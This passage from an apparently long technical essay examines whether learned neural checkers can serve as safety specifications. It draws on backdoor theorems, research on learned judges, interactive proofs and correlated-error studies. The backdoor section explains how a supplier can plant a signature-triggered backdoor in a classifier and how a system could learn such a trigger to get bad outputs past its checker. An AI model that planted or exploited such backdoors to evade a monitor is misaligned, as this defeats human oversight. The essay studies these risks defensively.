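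In each of those proofs, an exact rule supplied the right answer for every input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the same method certifies a wrong rule, such as an outdated tax schedule, just as readily. For stop signs, the closest equivalent is an artificial scene like Yang and Rinard's road. An engineer could place a standard sign against a plain background, calculate every pixel from the camera's position, and use a solver to check whether g ever outputs "no". A successful proof would be evidence about what g's "yes" means, because people defined the sign in the scene. But it would cover only clean signs in that scene, not faded or snow-covered ones. The engineer could also prove that f brakes in the same scene without using g.

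An auditor can check monotonicity without defining a stop sign. Monotonicity requires that g's score never fall when some feature of the input increases. The toy checker from earlier, whose "image" consists of redness x₁ and clarity of lettering x₂, computes G = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both weights are positive, so more redness or clearer lettering can never lower G. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.75, G is 0.5 and the output is "yes". Because G is monotonic, this one test guarantees a "yes" for every input that is at least as red and as clear, which is a sixteenth of the domain.

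But the toy checker is monotone even though it misses the faded sign at x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.7, and a checker that always outputs "no" is monotone too. Monotonicity shows that g behaves regularly, but not that it recognises stop signs. The property is also hard to apply to photographs, because making one pixel brighter has no fixed relation to whether a sign is there.

Invariance suits photographs better. An auditor could require g to give the same answer when the whole picture shifts by two pixels, as long as the sign stays in view. A solver can check this in one query by giving the original picture to one copy of g and the shifted picture to another. The narrow task helps the auditor here, because a driving network should often respond differently when the road shifts in the picture. The requirement therefore makes sense for f only when there is a stop sign, and stating that condition again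 requires a definition of "stop sign".

If an annotator has confirmed that a photograph shows a stop sign, and g outputs "yes" for it, then invariance means g is also right about all the shifted versions. Without the label, invariance doesn't show that g recognises stop signs, because a network that recognises red balloons could pass the same check.

### Interpretability and readable code

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that such explanations might support stronger safety bounds than testing alone. A small detector with one task should be easier to explain this way than a driving network, although it can still combine its inputs in ways that people find hard to describe.

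Suppose an analyst finds that one group of neurons in g responds to red areas, another to eight-sided outlines and a third to white letters. If g outputs "yes" whenever at least two groups are active, the analyst can predict, before anyone photographs these cases, that g will mistake a red octagonal balloon for a stop sign and miss a sign covered in thick snow. People can compare these features with what they know about stop signs, so this evidence bears on whether g captures what a stop sign is, not just on whether it behaves regularly.

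The description of each feature is itself a hypothesis. The analyst calls a group of neurons an outline detector because it responded to octagons in the pictures she examined, but it may respond equally to round signs. Checking the description requires more pictures, so the problem of establishing what g recognises recurs for each part of g. It may be easier to solve for the parts, because an octagon has a definition, unlike a stop sign in the street.

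A plausible explanation can also turn out to be wrong. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network had learned to use local patterns to judge whether stones were safe, a method that would fail on large rings. To test whether convolution was to blame, Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer, which had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play training is the cause, but this is also a hypothesis.

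An engineer could go further and replace g with readable code. She would collect g's answers on many pictures, fit a short program to them (such as a set of rules about colour and outline), and look for pictures on which the program and g disagree. A person would then decide which is right. This is a form of distillation, which means fitting a simpler model to reproduce the answers of a more complex one.

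Even if the program reproduces g perfectly, that doesn't show that g recognises stop signs. But people can read the program and object to a rule, such as a minimum width of 20 pixels. The engineer could then write the program into the specification and discard g. However, a program short enough to read would probably overlook more signs in real photographs than g does, and each overlooked sign could mean a missed failure.

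Bhattacharjee and colleagues went the other way, from a rule to a network, and acknowledge that for a rule on its own "the program itself is simpler". A network that computes a known rule is mainly useful where a machine can run only networks, or as part of a larger network. Neither use applies to a checker that exists only inside a specification, because an engineer can give the rule directly to the solver if the query language can express it.

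### Backdoors from an untrusted supplier

Inspection is harder if the supplier of g is dishonest, because the supplier could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a secret signal. Dalrymple and colleagues mention backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect as an extreme case of what testing can miss. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved two results about such backdoors, under different assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

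One result is that, if secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can alter any classifier in a way that an auditor who can only run it can't feasibly detect. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The supplier adds a component to the network that reads part of the input as a signed message and changes the answer if the signature is valid. The supplier can then make tiny changes to any picture so that it carries a valid signature. To find an input on which the altered network differs from the honest version, the auditor would have to forge a signature. The result doesn't cover an auditor who reads the weights, because the added component might be visible there.

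The other result covers auditors who have all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple kinds of network, including those built on random Fourier features and those with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. The supplier uses the agreed training method and data, but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers to contain a hidden direction. Moving a picture slightly in that direction changes the network's answer. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. This follows from the assumed hardness of continuous learning with errors, a problem related to those used in modern cryptography, for the Fourier networks, and of a version of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem of finding a hidden pattern in noise, for the ReLU networks.

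Under the same assumptions, the theorem also implies that no efficient, sound verification tool can prove that even the honest networks' answers are stable under small changes. A sound tool can never prove this for a backdoored network, because its answers aren't stable. If the tool could quickly prove it for the honest version, its success or failure would reveal the backdoor, which contradicts the theorem.

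The theorems don't show that every checker could hide such a backdoor. The result about readable weights doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, where training adjusts every layer. Both results describe how the auditor's work grows with the size of the problem, so they don't rule out using a solver to search a very small network exhaustively. A detector with 15 hidden neurons is almost certainly too small to check a digital signature. This is a good argument for a small checker, provided it is still large enough to recognise stop signs.

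Suppose a car manufacturer buys g from a supplier who has hidden a backdoor in it. The agreement proof remains valid, but g outputs "no" on a sign that carries the secret signal, so the proof no longer guarantees that f will brake. The car might still stop, because the backdoor is in g and not in f. The danger is greater when the checker judges a system's outputs, because a system that had learned the signal could add it to its bad outputs. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by training g itself. If it has to use a supplier, it could insist on supplying the random numbers for the training and rerunning it to check the result, which blocks the method used in the second theorem.

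### Whether partial understanding is enough

Being able to inspect g supports using a learned checker only if a partial understanding of g is useful. Engineers who understood g completely could write down the rule it follows and use that as an ordinary specification, with no network in it. If they didn't understand g at all, they would have only tests.

An auditor can know that g has a property without knowing everything g does. For instance, a proof that g ignores everything outside one region of the picture would rule out errors caused by the background elsewhere, and it needs no definition of a stop sign. Every correct detector should have certain properties of this kind. Having them all doesn't guarantee that a detector is correct, but an auditor who finds one missing has reason to think the detector is flawed.

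Partial understanding can also reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given limit on the miss rate. Suppose an audit establishes that g overlooks no signs on 90 per cent of the frames the car meets, and a computer can identify those frames. The tester can then use all 3,000 labels on random frames from the other 10 per cent. If g overlooks no sign in the labelled frames, its miss rate on that 10 per cent is at most 0.1 per cent, so its miss rate over all frames is at most 0.01 per cent. If the labels were spread over all frames, only about 300 would fall in the uncertain 10 per cent, and the overall limit would stay at 0.1 per cent.

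The 90 per cent needs a source, however, and one possible source is a readable rule that a frame with no red area contains no stop sign. If the rule is right, those frames contain no sign for g to overlook or for f to fail to brake for, so testing f directly saves just as many labels. The rule is also wrong for a sign covered in snow, although anyone who reads it can see why.

Partial understanding therefore avoids the dilemma, but it favours g only when it is easier to obtain for g than for f. Invariance to small shifts meets that condition. It doesn't reduce the limit on g's average miss rate, because a random sample already includes signs in all positions, and a g that misses a sign in one position will also miss it in the shifted ones. It helps against someone who searches for a position in which g fails on a sign that it otherwise recognises. The shift proof shows that if g recognises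 a sign, it still does so when the sign is shifted by up to two pixels, and the agreement proof then guarantees that the car brakes for the sign in all of those positions.

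## Whether judging is easier than generating

When a checker judges what the system has produced, a defender can argue that g deserves more trust than f even if the two networks are the same size, because recognising a good output takes less ability than producing one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike treats this as a general principle. People will struggle to find the subtle bugs in an entire code base written by a language model, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real.

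### Less computation, less training or fewer errors

"Easier" can mean that judging takes less computation, needs less training, or leads to fewer errors. Only the last would support the reply, because the limit on f's failure rate depends on how often g accepts a bad output. A checker that accepts everything needs no training and almost no computation, but it catches no bad outputs.

A network can learn to judge without learning to generate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the example of Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. These routes can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. One type of checker scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability under a language model. The paper proves that such a checker can separate right answers from wrong ones even if training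 raises the probability of right answers by no more than a constant factor. For example, a model that used to produce a correct route once in a billion attempts might now do so twice in a billion. That increase could be enough to recognise correct routes, but the model would still almost never produce one. The paper supports this with an experiment on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The result doesn't show that learned judges are accurate on tasks with no exact rule.

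A checker that judges outputs needs more than a low average error rate, because even after an agreement proof, f can still produce any bad output that g accepts. A developer who wants to limit f's failure rate using evidence about g alone therefore has to count every input on which g would accept at least one bad output, whether or not f produces it. An exact checker has no such inputs, but for a learned checker they can include nearly every input. If a question has a thousand possible bad answers and g accepts each with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that g accepts at least one is more than 99.99 per cent.

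In practice, f might never produce the bad answers that g accepts, but showing this takes evidence about f. f is also more likely to produce them if a developer has trained it to satisfy g. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of a good verifier, which has to be accurate, efficient and robust under optimisation. Robustness means that a generator trained against the verifier can't systematically get false claims accepted. According to the paper, such verifiers exist only where there are formal rules, as in checking mathematical proofs, running programs and playing games. It argues that human raters and learned judges all fail under enough optimisation.

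### Exact checkers

The reply is sound for tasks with an exact, fast check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. In both examples, the checker applies the definition of a correct answer, so it makes no errors, however the answer was produced.

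Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, made this idea into a method. Their program checkers test a program's answer on each input as it arises, instead of proving the program correct on all inputs. They require a checker to be much faster than the program it checks, to keep it from simply solving the problem again and comparing answers. Agreement between two such solutions would be weak evidence, because both programs might contain the same mistake. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, explain that a checker faster than any correct algorithm for the task must work differently from those algorithms.

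One of their checkers tests whether a program has sorted a list. Suppose the program returns a million different numbers that should be in increasing order. The checker picks an entry at random and looks for it by binary search. It compares the entry with the middle one, continues in the half where the entry should be, and repeats this about 20 times. If the list is sorted, the search always finds the entry.

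Any two entries that pass this test are in the right order, because their searches separate with the smaller number to the left and the larger to the right. So if at most 1 per cent of the entries would fail, deleting them leaves a sorted list. If more than 1 per cent would fail, 300 random searches have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Those searches take about 6,000 comparisons, whereas sorting the list takes about 20 million. The checker also looks up randomly chosen numbers from the original list, in case the program has replaced some of them. These tests work even if somebody designed the program to cheat, as long as it can't predict the random choices.

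A learned judge may also be faster than the system it judges without working differently. A faster judge has to use a different method only if every correct method for the task is slow. A small stop-sign detector can run much faster than a driving network and still rely on the same misleading image features.

### Networks as certificates and as specifications

A network can also do the hard part of a proof without anybody having to trust it. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, prove that hardware designs meet requirements for as long as they run. One such requirement might be that a circuit eventually grants every request. The method has four steps:

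1. A standard tool turns the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine that runs alongside the circuit and passes through certain marked states infinitely often if the circuit violates the requirement.
2. A network learns from random runs to assign a number to each combined state of the circuit and the automaton. The number must never rise from one step to the next, and it must fall whenever the automaton leaves a marked state.
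3. A solver searches all possible steps for one that breaks either rule.
4. If the solver finds such a step, the network can learn from it and the procedure starts again. If there is no such step, the proof is complete.

The proof works because the numbers can't fall forever, so the automaton can't pass through marked states infinitely often. For example, if a timer counts down from 7 to 0 before the circuit grants a waiting request, the number would be the timer's value. Giacobbe and colleagues tried the method on 194 hardware problems. With time limits under five hours, it completed on average 60 per cent more tasks than ABC, an academic tool, and 11 per cent more than the leading commercial tool.

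The network in this method is a certificate, which the solver checks against rules that people wrote. If the network is badly trained, the developers lose time but don't get a false proof. In a neural specification, however, a network such as a stop-sign detector is part of the claim being proved, and the solver has no rule to check it against.

Suppose a fault sets every weight and bias to zero in both the neural certificate and the stop-sign detector. The certificate then assigns the same number to every state, and the solver reports that the number doesn't fall where it should. The detector never outputs "yes", so the agreement proof succeeds vacuously and the solver reports no fault. The success of neural certificates is therefore not evidence that neural specifications are trustworthy. A certificate can't solve the stop-sign problem, because the solver would need an exact rule for what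 the certificate has to show.

### How accurate learned judges are

Developers use language models as judges where there is no exact rule, for instance to decide whether a research report is logically consistent. The most direct way to test whether judging is easier than generating would be to have the same model solve a set of tasks and judge answers to them, then compare the error rates. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that people have used the supposed advantage of judging as an engineering tool more often than they have measured it.

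*The Future of Facts* reviews measurements that don't all show judging to be easier than generating. One study found no advantage for judging when it tested Qwen-2, a language model, on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. Another, by West and colleagues, documented tasks on which models generate better than they judge. *The Future of Facts* links the Natural Questions result to facts that are already widely covered, and doesn't conclude that judging has no advantage for facts. Still, the word "Canberra" doesn't itself show that it names the capital of Australia, so a judge with no other source has to know the answer already.

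The best models check single requirements about as accurately as people do. Peng and colleagues compared both with the final labels agreed after human disputes, using a benchmark of research reports and records of coding work. People scored 94.5 per cent on the reports and 90.5 per cent on the coding records, in both cases within about a point of the best model. This suggests that a model can replace one round of human labelling without much loss of accuracy. Establishing whether judging is easier than generating would require comparing these scores with how often the same models break the requirements in their own work.

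Many of the judges' mistakes would become missed failures in a neural specification. Peng and colleagues found that models often treat partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole requirement. In an example based on a real case, an assistant correctly refuses to reveal a secret key but mentions the hidden rule behind the refusal, which it was also supposed to keep secret. The judge passes the answer because the refusal was correct. Models also add demands that aren't in the requirement, which would produce false counterexamples.

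On the coding records, instructing the judges to require explicit and complete compliance raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the same judge helped for the first three to five votes but changed little after that, because repetition doesn't remove the judge's consistent mistakes.

Model judges make mistakes even when they only have to pick the better of two outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model score pairs of attempts at the same task, using tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Standard judges gave both attempts the same score in 27 per cent of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduced ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of taking the most likely one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model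 from 2025, this averaging and a finer scoring scale raised the share of correct comparisons from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. Combining three separate criteria raised it to 78.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

On this benchmark, generating a correct solution at least once was easier than recognising it. When Kwok and colleagues pooled attempts from the whole public leaderboard, at least one was correct for 98.9 per cent of the tasks, but the attempts their verifier chose solved only 86.5 per cent. If the verifier chose from the same pool, it missed an available solution on about one task in eight. Kwok and colleagues still report 86.5 per cent as the best result on the benchmark, so a judge can improve a system's results while being far too unreliable for a safety argument.

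Choosing the output with the highest score also tends to favour outputs that the judge overrates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates this for a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Choosing the best-scoring of 4,096 candidates gives 50.2 per cent of the improvement a perfect judge would give. In such a model, the winner's score is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only about 1.8 above. The simulation is a mild case, because true quality keeps rising with the number of candidates. Gao and colleagues (2023), cited in the paper, optimised against a fixed learned reward model and found that true quality eventually fell while the model's score kept rising.

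Results for weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a judge improved results most for weak to medium generators. This could be explained entirely by strong generators making fewer errors to catch, but their remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. A safety case would normally cover a system that its developers have already trained until it rarely fails.

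### Whether models know when a judge is needed

Somebody also has to decide which parts of a specification need a learned judge. Code can check whether a firm has kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate". In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to sort 832 conditions into these two kinds. The conditions included parts of the EU AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, and rules for a working AI agent.

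The models' agreement had a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on the legal texts (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Of the 231 legal conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as suitable for code and Llama-3.1-70B classified 145. On the agent's rules, all four models tended to choose code. GPT-4o assigned 71 per cent of the conditions that needed judgement to code, so a system relying on it would have certified compliance that nobody had assessed.

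These error rates are uncertain, because language models also supplied most of the reference answers, and the four models are no longer recent. But a newer model did worse, wrongly assigning to code 92 per cent of the agent conditions that needed judgement. A person also sorted 53 of the FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers, and agreement was again low.

Rhodes first tried to confirm the sorting by checking whether each piece of code agreed with another model acting as judge. Agreement ranged from 30 to 77 per cent across groups of conditions, but the groups with more agreement didn't have a larger share of conditions that code could actually settle. He then replaced the judge with a direct test: the code must read data that the agent can't alter, change its verdict when the relevant facts change, and keep its verdict when only the wording changes. The test rejected most of the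 wrongly admitted conditions, but also some that code could have settled.

The sorting problem doesn't arise in the stop-sign example because an engineer decides by hand that only "stop sign" needs a neural network. The problem would matter for specifications that AI systems assemble themselves.

### Wentworth's argument against the general claim

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people believe verification is easy because they choose their examples selectively. They often think of NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, which would make checking a solution easier than finding one. But NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample from outside NP is the task of writing a program that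 halts, which anyone can do, even though no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

A version of Cook's example shows that the difficulty of judging depends heavily on what the judge receives. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes. A judge given only the product would find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but could do so almost immediately if also given the primes.

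Critics of Wentworth's argument replied that people who delegate work can send back anything they can't follow. For example, if it isn't obvious that a program halts, they can ask for a clearer one. The critics also pointed out, as Leike does, that a bug is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries, because a judge that has to be right about every possible output must also be right about outputs designed to fool it.

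An agreement proof depends on judging that code is acceptable, which is harder than confirming a bug. Confirming a bug means looking at one place in the code, while accepting the code amounts to judging that it has no serious bugs anywhere. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but can be tested quickly. A quick test would show that photographs load, but not that private messages are hidden from strangers.

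The critics' suggestion still has some value for neural specifications. If g rejects every output that is not clearly good, it will miss fewer failures, and the developer can retrain f to produce clearer outputs until the proof succeeds. However, this also rules out good outputs that g rejects. The approach assumes that the outputs g accepts as clearly good really are good, and retraining f against g can make that assumption less reliable.

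### Recognising the sign is part of driving

A stop-sign detector doesn't judge f's output, so the reply doesn't directly apply to it. To brake reliably for stop signs, f also has to detect them in some form, so g performs part of f's task, not an easier version of it. f can also fail by detecting a sign and choosing the wrong command, and the proof rules this out wherever g outputs "yes". But if f fails mainly because signs are faded or partly hidden, g has to recognise those same signs.

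Judging the command would not be much easier than generating it. In the example by Xie and colleagues, f chooses from four commands. Suppose that exactly one command is right for each picture, and that a judge is wrong about any given command on at most one picture in a thousand. A developer could give the judge all four commands and use whichever one it accepts. This fails only if the judge is wrong about at least one of the four, which happens on at most four pictures in a thousand. Anyone with such a judge can therefore build a driver whose error rate is at most four times the judge's. Judging can be much easier than generating when there are too many possible outputs to try, as in factorising large numbers, but not when f chooses from a short list.

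A checker can be more accurate than f if it receives more information. If g also had the next two seconds of video, in which the car gets closer to the sign, it could recognise signs that were too small or blurred in the first picture. The extra frames would help f too, though, if it could wait for them. The proof would also have to cover sequences of pictures, and the developer would need another condition to exclude sequences that no moving camera could record.

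The claim that judging is easier than generating is more plausible if the system produces pictures. The discriminator in the verification competition, for example, estimates one distance, while the generator has to produce every pixel. But visual judges still make many mistakes. On a robotics benchmark, Kwok and colleagues' method chose the better of two recorded attempts in only 87.4 per cent of comparisons.

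### Neural interactive proofs

A weak judge can sometimes become much more reliable by questioning a stronger system. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In a standard example, the prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. The prover can always answer correctly if the graphs differ, but can only guess if they are the same apart from the labels. If the verifier repeats the test 20 times, the chance that a guessing prover gets every answer right is about one in a million.

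Unlike learned judges, this protocol is sound, which means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does. Interactive proofs must also be complete, which means that an honest prover can usually convince the verifier of a true claim.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day use trained networks as both prover and verifier. Their method is for tasks that are impractical to specify formally, such as deciding whether code does what a plain-language description requires. They assume that the prover can solve the task, that the verifier can't solve it alone, and that the two have partly conflicting goals. The verifier aims to give the right verdict, and it learns how to question the prover from labelled examples drawn from the same distribution as the inputs it will judge.

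Because the verifier learns from examples, its soundness no longer follows from the protocol. Training usually minimises the average error, and a verifier with a low average error can still accept some bad code. Hammond and Adam-Day say that training for safety-critical uses should ideally minimise the worst-case error instead. But labelled examples reveal the worst case only among those examples, so they can't rule out other inputs that would fool the verifier.

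Even perfect training may not produce a sound verifier. In an earlier protocol by Anil and colleagues (2021), the prover sends a single message and the verifier then decides. Training ideally reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier uses its best strategy, given that the prover will respond in its own interest. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for some problems that have a valid proof system, reaching this equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for obtaining one. To overcome this, they propose a protocol with several rounds of messages.

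Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether judging is easier than generating. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with two provers debating than with a single adviser, but debate gave them relatively little advantage over judging without help. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier against provers over several rounds, and the verifier became more robust to adversarial attacks.

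For stop signs, a prover could help by drawing a box around the sign, so that the verifier need only examine that part of the picture. But a missed failure involves a claim that there is no sign, and a box cannot show that a sign is absent. A debate could help here, with one prover claiming that there is no sign and another trying to refute the claim by pointing to one. The verifier would then wrongly accept "no sign" only if the opposing prover overlooked the sign or the verifier rejected a correct box. The developer would have to measure how often each of these errors happens on labelled photographs. An agreement proof that used the debate as its checker would also have to include the provers and the verifier in the query along with f.

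## Whether separate training makes agreement count as evidence

A defender of neural specifications can concede that the checker, g, is no better than the system, f, as long as the two networks make different mistakes. If the pictures that f gets wrong are no harder for g than any others, the two will rarely fail together, so few failures will go unnoticed. Xie and colleagues therefore want developers to train g on different data and preferably with a different architecture. Whether that is enough depends on how often separately built systems still fail on the same inputs.

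### What a clean agreement test shows

Suppose f fails to brake on 1 per cent of pictures and g overlooks 5 per cent of stop signs. Real rates should be far lower, but these make the arithmetic easy. If the errors are independent, g also overlooks 5 per cent of the signs for which f fails to brake. In an agreement test on 10,000 pictures, f would fail about 100 times, and g would output "yes" on about 95 of those pictures, so the test should find about 95 violations. If it finds none, either f fails much less often than 1 per cent or g overlooks the same signs for which f fails to brake.

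A developer who could rule out shared errors would get a strong result from a mediocre checker. By the rule of three, if a test on 10,000 pictures finds no violations, the violation rate is at most about 0.03 per cent. If the errors are independent, 95 per cent of f's failures show up as violations, so f's failure rate is at most about 0.032 per cent. Without independence, the developer has to add g's miss rate to the violation rate, and the limit could be as high as 5 per cent. The test can't rule out shared errors, because a failure that g misses doesn't count as a violation.

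Independence is even harder to assume once f has been proved to agree with g. On the proved domain, g overlooks the sign in all of f's remaining failures, not 5 per cent of them, so multiplying 1 per cent by 5 per cent to get 0.05 per cent is wrong for a verified f. The 5 per cent figure could hold only if f had no failures left on that domain, so a developer who still assumes independence after the proof is assuming that f never fails there.

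### Running the checker in the car

Multiplying the two rates is correct for a different design, in which the manufacturer runs g in the car and the car brakes whenever g outputs "yes", even if f doesn't brake. The car then fails only when f fails and g overlooks the sign, so if their errors were independent, the failure rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

If f is verified, the veto never fires on the proved domain, because f has been proved to brake for every picture there on which g outputs "yes". The veto also makes the whole car satisfy the neural specification when f is unverified, without any solver. If the developer instead retrains f until it brakes for every sign g recognises, and nothing else about f changes, the failure rate is again 0.05 per cent.

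For stop signs, then, a veto achieves what the proof achieves, and it also works on pictures outside the proof's domain. It needs little computing power, since a g small enough for a solver to analyse is small enough to run in a car. A proof has an advantage when there is no safe output to substitute, for example when g rejects a written report and somebody still needs one. It also helps when several rules apply. Two vetoes might require opposite commands on the same picture, but a proof that f obeys both rules shows that they never conflict within the domain.

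### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers relied on the assumption that separately written programs make independent errors long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a machine runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a common argument that this also makes testing cheaper, because a tester can run two versions on many inputs and assume that the output is right whenever they agree. Two earlier experiments had judged their programs by this kind of agreement test, so they could not have detected an error that both versions shared.

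Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each version because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a separate reference program.

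Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post, estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the failures had been independent, the two versions' individual failure rates would predict an overlap of 0.3 inputs. Version 20 was right on 99.9 per cent of all inputs, but as a checker for version 8 it would have been wrong on every input where version 8 failed.

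Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

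Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. They also said that N-version programming could still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

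### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate development doesn't produce independent failures. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random from this collection both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

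chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. Programs written by teams with no contact can therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

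The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose that every separately trained network fails half the time on the same 1 per cent of stop-sign pictures, perhaps those with snow or glare, and never fails on the rest. Each network then fails on 0.5 per cent of all the pictures. If failures were independent, two networks would both fail on 0.0025 per cent. But they both fail on a quarter of the hard pictures, or 0.25 per cent of the total, which is a hundred times as many. A veto would therefore halve f's failure rate instead of dividing it by 200.

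Making the networks more reliable doesn't make their failures independent. If only one picture in 10,000 were hard, both networks would fail far less often, but joint failures would be 10,000 times as common as they would be if the networks failed independently.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs that might have been built. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a particular pair can do better than this average, and that two programs might even fail on completely different inputs. A developer who wants to rely on f and g doing better than the average has to show that they do.

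### Measurements on language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors among language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the smaller group, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and 42 per cent of the time in the larger group, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, which supports the advice from Xie and colleagues to use a different architecture. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

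These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong about the same question. For a stop-sign detector, only that frequency matters, because two networks that miss the same sign give the same wrong answer. The percentages are more relevant to a checker that answers a question itself and compares its answer with the system's. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. They recommend measuring each model-judge pair's error rates against true answers, which again requires labels.

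Adding models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70 per cent of the time would be right on about 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions.

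Programs written by language models also tend to fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five solutions raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the solutions came from one model, that share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also examined the code by hand and found that even programs with different patterns of failure often shared an underlying fault.

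In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python or Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The programming language made almost no difference. According to Shape of Code, 426 inputs caused joint failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. Since there were only 429 such inputs overall, at least 416 must have caused joint failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

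Shared errors make a second opinion less valuable than it would be if errors were independent, but it is still useful. In the same experiment, a majority vote of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and 68 per cent of the possible trios never failed.

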